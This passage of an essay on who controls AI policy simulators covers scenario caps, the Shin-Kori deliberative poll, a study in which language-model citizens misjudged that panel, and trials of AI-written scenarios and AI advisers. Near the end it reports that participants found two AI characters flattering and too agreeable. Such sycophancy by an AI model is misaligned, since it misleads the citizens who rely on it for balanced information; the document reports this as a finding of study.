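An opponent who can easily run simulations could overwhelm the ministry's case with 500 scenarios, and the ministry could reply with 500 more. Viewers might give up, or look only at scenarios from the side they already liked. More facts can also make judgments worse, as they did when naive readers estimated the prices of homes around Minneapolis.

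A cap would prevent this. Each side might get two scenarios and one extra metric on the main screen, with everything else in a public file. Opponents would also have to decide which objections matter most. A cap works badly if a policy has many small harms and one large benefit, because the harms won't fit. The opponent should then be able to combine the harms into one measure, such as the number of households that suffer at least one.

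Vividness is a harder problem. If the opponent shows a family losing its home, the ministry has a reason to film a young couple buying their first one, and the public may end up choosing between films. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that competition alone wouldn't correct this, because the side with the more gripping material would win. The design could let each side pick its scenarios and metrics but show them all in a common template, in the same units, at the same size and over the same period. If one side has a personal story, the other would get one too, and each story would appear with the share of households it represents.

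A plain template will suit some arguments better than others, because job losses are easier to put in a table than a loss of trust between neighbours. Opponents should have room for a short written statement about effects they think matter but nobody can simulate.

### Unequal resources

A ministry may have its own economists, confidential tax records and a simulator that took years to build, while a tenants' group may have a few volunteers. A contest between their scenarios could then be worse than a single preview, because viewers might take a weak reply as proof that the ministry's plan has no serious faults. Weak arguments sometimes backfired in Chong and Druckman's experiment, so an underfunded opponent could help the plan it opposes.

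AI closes part of this gap. A small group can now have a model draft hundreds of scenarios, and the policy debating experiment suggests that software can also prepare a competent case. But the ministry can use the same tools, probably with more computing power and better data, so access to the same chatbot doesn't guarantee the group access to the same evidence.

The opponent therefore needs the same simulator as the ministry, the same data in a form that protects privacy, and the same budget for runs. It also needs enough time and money to hire someone who understands the model, and permission to change the model's structure as well as its settings. If it can change only the settings, it can search only for bad outcomes that the ministry's model can produce. Even a well-funded opponent may not try very hard if the ministry appoints it.

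## Sharing control over which futures are simulated

Under pluralistic control, no ministry appoints its own opponent. Several groups with different values decide, together or each for itself, what the simulator runs.

Take the city that is considering a congestion charge. It could set up a joint body of drivers, shopkeepers, bus users and residents to agree on one set of scenarios. It could pay each group to commission a preview of its own. Or it could put the simulator online and let people ask their own questions. Somebody else keeps part of the power in every case:

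| Arrangement | Who controls the options | Who controls the model | Who controls the default view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint body | The body, within a question that someone else usually sets | Whoever builds or buys the simulator | The body, or the staff who draft for it |
| Separate commissions | Each group that the city recognises | Each group, if it can afford its own model | Whoever puts the results on one page |
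| Individual querying | Each user, among the options the simulator can handle | The developer | The developer |

A joint body gives the public one chart to argue about, but its majority can vote to leave out an awkward scenario. Letting each group commission its own simulations prevents that, but the figures may not be comparable, and a group can refuse to take part, as several Dutch parties did with CPB's costings. Most of the evidence is about joint bodies, because governments have convened citizen panels for decades, though rarely to choose simulations.

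### Who sets the question

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually drawn by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. A deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material and discuss it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* argues for such samples because technocrats who decide alone have to use somebody's values, and open meetings attract lobbyists and people who already feel strongly.

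Someone else usually chooses the question that members of a citizens' assembly discuss. Ireland's parliament gave the Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 its list of topics, which included abortion and climate change. In 2012, Japan's government held a deliberative poll on what share of the country's electricity should come from nuclear power in 2030 (Matsui, 2020). Participants compared three options the government had chosen: zero, 15 percent, and 20 to 25 percent. According to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, support for zero rose from 32.6 to 46.7 percent over three surveys. The poll couldn't measure how many people would have preferred a share that wasn't on the list.

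In the German-speaking community of eastern Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot from former assembly members, picks the topics for new assemblies. A third of the council leaves every six months.

Organisers of deliberative polls normally ask an advisory group whose members have opposing interests to check that the briefing material is balanced. South Korea went further in 2017 and let the two sides write much of it.

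### The Shin-Kori booklet

President Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two nuclear reactors on the south-east coast, but builders had already finished almost 29 percent of the work. Moon suspended construction and asked a citizen panel whether to resume it.

*A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process* (Kim, Lee and Lim, 2018) describes who ran the process. Neutral institutes nominated 29 people for the organising committee, the two sides struck out 12, and eight of the rest were appointed. The Prime Minister named the chair. Energy experts and people with a direct stake could not serve, and residents near the plant could not join the citizen panel, though some spoke in discussions.

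The committee surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part. It drew 500 of them at random, matching the public by sex, age and initial opinion, and 471 completed the process.

According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, the committee wrote two chapters of the 70-page booklet, one on the process and one on the science and history of nuclear power. Supporters and opponents of construction wrote a chapter each, and those two chapters appeared in reverse order in a random half of the copies. Experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments.

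The sides fought over the text for weeks. In *국민과 시민참여단의 알 권리를 보장하라* (2017), a statement demanding full information for citizens, the delegation for resuming construction said that its opponents had read its chapter, rewritten nearly half of their own, and threatened to walk out unless the committee accepted the new text. The delegation compared this to resitting an exam after seeing the answers, but gave way. Most of its experts worked for state-funded institutes or the state-owned reactor operator, so it also protested when the committee asked ministries to stop such bodies from helping its campaign.

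Both sides had agreed to print unresolved objections as footnotes. The Korean Nuclear Society, which favoured construction, complained in *원칙과 공정성을 지키지 못한 시민참여단 숙의자료 유감* (2017) that its side had raised 19 objections and that opponents had acted on two, footnoted five and ignored the other 12.

One objection was about an evacuation simulation. The opponents wrote in their chapter that people would need more than 22 hours to get 20 kilometres away from the plant, while the society preferred the operator's estimate of five and a half hours. The longer estimate assumed that 1.7 million people would leave by car, three to a vehicle, with no traffic control. The shorter one assumed that 158,000 people would leave, some by bus or train, with controls on the main roads. An expert could confirm that the simulations had produced those figures, but that would not settle how many people would try to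 leave.

The society also objected to the opponents' chapter's claim that household electricity prices in Japan had risen 4 percent between 2010 and 2014. The society put the rise at 25 percent because it measured prices in yen, while the chapter had converted them to dollars as the yen was falling. The society had the better case here, since Japanese households pay their bills in yen.

Both sides complained about fairness, though that doesn't prove the balance was right. Korea JoongAng Daily's editorial *An unfair conclusion* accused the government of campaigning against the reactors while the panel was deliberating. Afterwards, *President Moon gives up on nuclear phase-out* (2017) described a "tilted playing field" from the anti-nuclear side's perspective and reported that some activists thought taking part had amounted to accepting construction.

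### How opinion moved

In the final vote, 59.5 percent of the panel chose to resume construction. On nuclear power in general, 53.2 percent wanted to reduce it, 35.5 percent to keep it at its current level and 9.7 percent to expand it. Moon accepted both results.

Few people seem to have changed their minds about the reactors themselves. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after the reading and lectures, and 59.2 percent after three days of discussion. The large change was in the number of undecided people, which fell from about 130 before the three days to about 13 after, according to *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019). If hardly anyone switched sides, the newly decided must have split roughly 59 to 41, much like everyone else.

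Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, suggests that undecided people chose what looked practical, because renewable energy couldn't replace the reactors immediately. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* instead blames the remit, arguing that a question about half-built reactors encouraged people to count money already spent. It also cites a criticism by Ko Haksoo, a Seoul National University professor, that asking about both the reactors and long-term policy tempted people to choose a compromise. The survey can't separate these explanations, but giving random halves of the panel different questionnaires would have helped to do so.

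The last speaker may also have influenced people's answers. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, noticed that many people mentioned local residents in their final written answers, though the materials had barely discussed compensating them. The opponents' closing speech, just before the survey, had described residents near another plant who wanted to move away. Kim and Yim conclude that the most recent information had biased the answers. But 71 of the 90 mentions of compensating residents were about what to do if construction stopped, whereas the speech was about harm from plants that keep running. Many people may have been thinking of the money residents would lose if the project ended.

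### A simulated panel gets it wrong

Replacing the citizens with simulated ones would have been much cheaper. Jang, Min and colleagues tested that idea in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (September 2026). They built 498 simulated citizens from real people's answers to the first Shin-Kori survey, giving each one the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens answered the question, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six. The researchers repeated this with six language models.

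| Support for resuming, among those who took a side | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Six models | 28.7% to 89.0% | 34.0% to 63.3% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

Five of the six models began with views significantly different from the real panel's. Reading the summaries lowered support for construction in five models, whereas support rose slightly among the real citizens. After the debates, a majority in every model favored halting construction, so a government that followed any of them would have cancelled the reactors.

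The debates didn't cause most of this. When the simulated citizens wrote their arguments without seeing anyone else's, the final results differed by at most 9 percentage points. Missing information doesn't explain it either, because all six models gave the real panel's decision when the researchers prompted them for it directly. Giving the plant a fictional name moved no model's result more than 2 points closer to the panel's.

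The simulated discussion was much less extensive than the real one, which had experts, moderators and question sessions. That might explain some of the later differences, but not the wrong starting views. A selector could shift the public's apparent opinion by 60 points just by choosing a different model, even before anyone had read anything.

Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to raise arguments for people to consider. A joint body could use them to draft possible scenarios, then decide for itself which to run. The researchers had no benchmark for judging the arguments, so this use remains untested.

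### Writing scenarios with ChatGPT in Borås

In a Swedish trial, people chose the elements of a scenario and AI wrote it. Persson, Amann and colleagues worked with ten managers at an energy and waste company owned by the municipality of Borås, as described in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*. At an earlier workshop, the managers had helped develop a table of trends in recycling. It had seven themes, such as energy prices and who handles the waste, each with two or three possible directions, which allows 288 combinations.

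Two groups each picked one direction per theme. A facilitator turned their choices into a prompt, and ChatGPT wrote the scenarios while the managers listened to a presentation. Everyone then discussed the drafts, and the facilitators revised them.

The managers controlled the assumptions but not how ChatGPT interpreted them. ChatGPT presented at least one trend that some managers had considered harmful as an improvement. A reader who saw only the finished scenario would not have known those managers' view of the trend. Persson and colleagues acknowledge that their method replaces one black box, the expert author, with another.

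Six managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that they felt some ownership of the scenarios, and half thought a scenario they had worked on was the most accurate. With six answers and no comparison group, the trial shows only that the method is workable. It also involved managers instead of the residents whose waste they collect.

*Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes a similar division of labour. The team consulted civic organisations, wrote 12 "seed" scenarios of how people might use AI in public debates, and then held workshops to revise them. Starting from a draft saves time, but the people revising it may never think of a scenario it leaves out.

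### Whoever picks the members

Sharing control could move it to the people who select the participants or write the rules. The Shin-Kori panel was free to reach its own conclusion, but the government set the question and the deadline, and the Prime Minister named the chair. Hong reports in *Jeonju City Public Deliberation Committee, Scenario Workshop Outline Solidified* that when the city of Jeonju planned a workshop on the future of a former textile site, a committee set the number of participants at 32 and decided how to draw them from different groups.

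Participants' opinions alone can't establish whether a process was fair. In a later Korean deliberation on nuclear waste, 96.1 percent of participants called the briefing material helpful, according to Asia Economy's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*. Yet the committee's chair had resigned, calling the process "half-hearted", as Kim reports in *Ministry of Industry*.

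The usual way to stop anyone from picking allies is to select members at random. This works best in large panels. In a joint body of 30 members, a group that makes up 5 percent of the public has a 21 percent chance of getting no seat. Organisers can reserve seats, but only for groups they have thought of. Random selection also doesn't change the question the panel is asked, and in practice the members are drawn only from people who are willing to come.

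Rotating the members, as eastern Belgium does, makes it harder for a minister or lobbyist to win their lasting support. But it also means that the permanent staff soon know the simulator better than anyone who is supposed to direct them.

Giving a minority the right to add scenarios addresses a preview's omissions more directly. Suppose most members of a joint body favour policy A from the earlier invented example and vote to show only the boom and steady scenarios. If any fifth of the members can add a scenario, supporters of policy B can restore the shock scenario. Similarly, Germany's Bundestag must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, which lets the opposition investigate a government that has a majority.

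In a randomly drawn body of 30, a view held by a tenth of the public has only a 7 percent chance of having the six supporters needed to meet a one-fifth threshold. If three signatures are enough, the chance rises to 59 percent. But if each member can sign only one request, lowering the threshold from six to three raises the maximum number of extra scenarios from five to ten, and viewers may not read that many. Members should also have the right to request metrics and options. In the Shin-Kori booklet, each side had a chapter regardless of how many supporters it had, but people who wanted to finish only one of the reactors had none.

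Open models would let people outside the body check its work. Anyone with both evacuation models could have simulated 1.7 million people evacuating with traffic control, or 158,000 without it, and found out which assumption explained most of the gap between their results. Such checks require skill, computing power and usable data. If a company's language model is part of the simulator, the company may change or withdraw that model before anyone can repeat the run. And a rerun on a volunteer's website has little influence unless the official preview has to link to it.

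The case for all four remedies rests mostly on argument. Shin-Kori shows that a government can let opponents veto organisers and write their own chapters, but no second panel ran under different rules for comparison. Someone always writes the rules, as the objection says, but it still matters whether that person can also exclude a scenario that a fifth of the members want shown.

### Letting people ask for themselves

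Letting people query the AI individually seems to avoid the problem, because there are no members to select. The closest test so far is *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), which combined shared information with individual conversations. In the study, 200 people, mostly in the UK, saw a street redesign based on a real project in Lausanne, half through text and pictures and half through an immersive video with the same facts. Everyone could then talk to two AI characters, a factual one called Flo and a more reflective one called Gustavo.

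People used Flo to find information missing from the shared material, which was modelled on the city's own documents and left out costs. Funding was the largest specific concern people raised, and one person asked whether taxes would go up. Flo could answer only because people in a pilot had asked similar questions and the researchers had added the information. People could expose the omission by asking questions, but the researchers still decided whether Flo could answer them.

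The shared material may also have influenced what people asked. Among those who saw the video, 54 percent of questions were about topics it covered, compared with 45 percent among those who saw text and pictures. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, a vivid default view makes people less likely to ask about topics it leaves out.

Some participants thought the characters were selling the project, and eight complained unprompted that the characters flattered or agreed too much. The experiment can't show whether the conversations changed anyone's decision, because everyone had access to them and at least 95 percent of both groups approved the redesign. Participants could also ask about only one plan and couldn't simulate another.

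With a full simulator, people might request only the futures that suit them. Suppose one neighbour asks how policies A and B would do in a boom and in steady conditions, while another asks about steady conditions and a shock. They could see different policies come out ahead, and neither would have any reason to doubt the figures. Nobody has tested how often people would use a policy simulator this way. But there is reason to worry, because in the health care experiment by Druckman and colleagues, people who could choose what to read mostly kept the view they had formed first.

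The developer's defaults would influence even a curious user. Someone who asks "What would policy A do to my income?" hasn't specified a baseline, a time horizon or the chance of a shock, so the software has to fill them in. If most people ask short questions, whoever sets those defaults chooses the future that most of them see, much as a central selector would.

Hausladen and colleagues argue for giving everyone the same core information before their individual conversations, because people don't know what they have failed to ask. A joint body could choose that core, and a minority of its members could have the right to add to it. The simulator could display its assumptions above each answer and show the same policy in the scenario where it does worst. The city could also publish the most common questions the simulator couldn't answer, and the joint body would then have to add them to the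 next preview or explain why it didn't.
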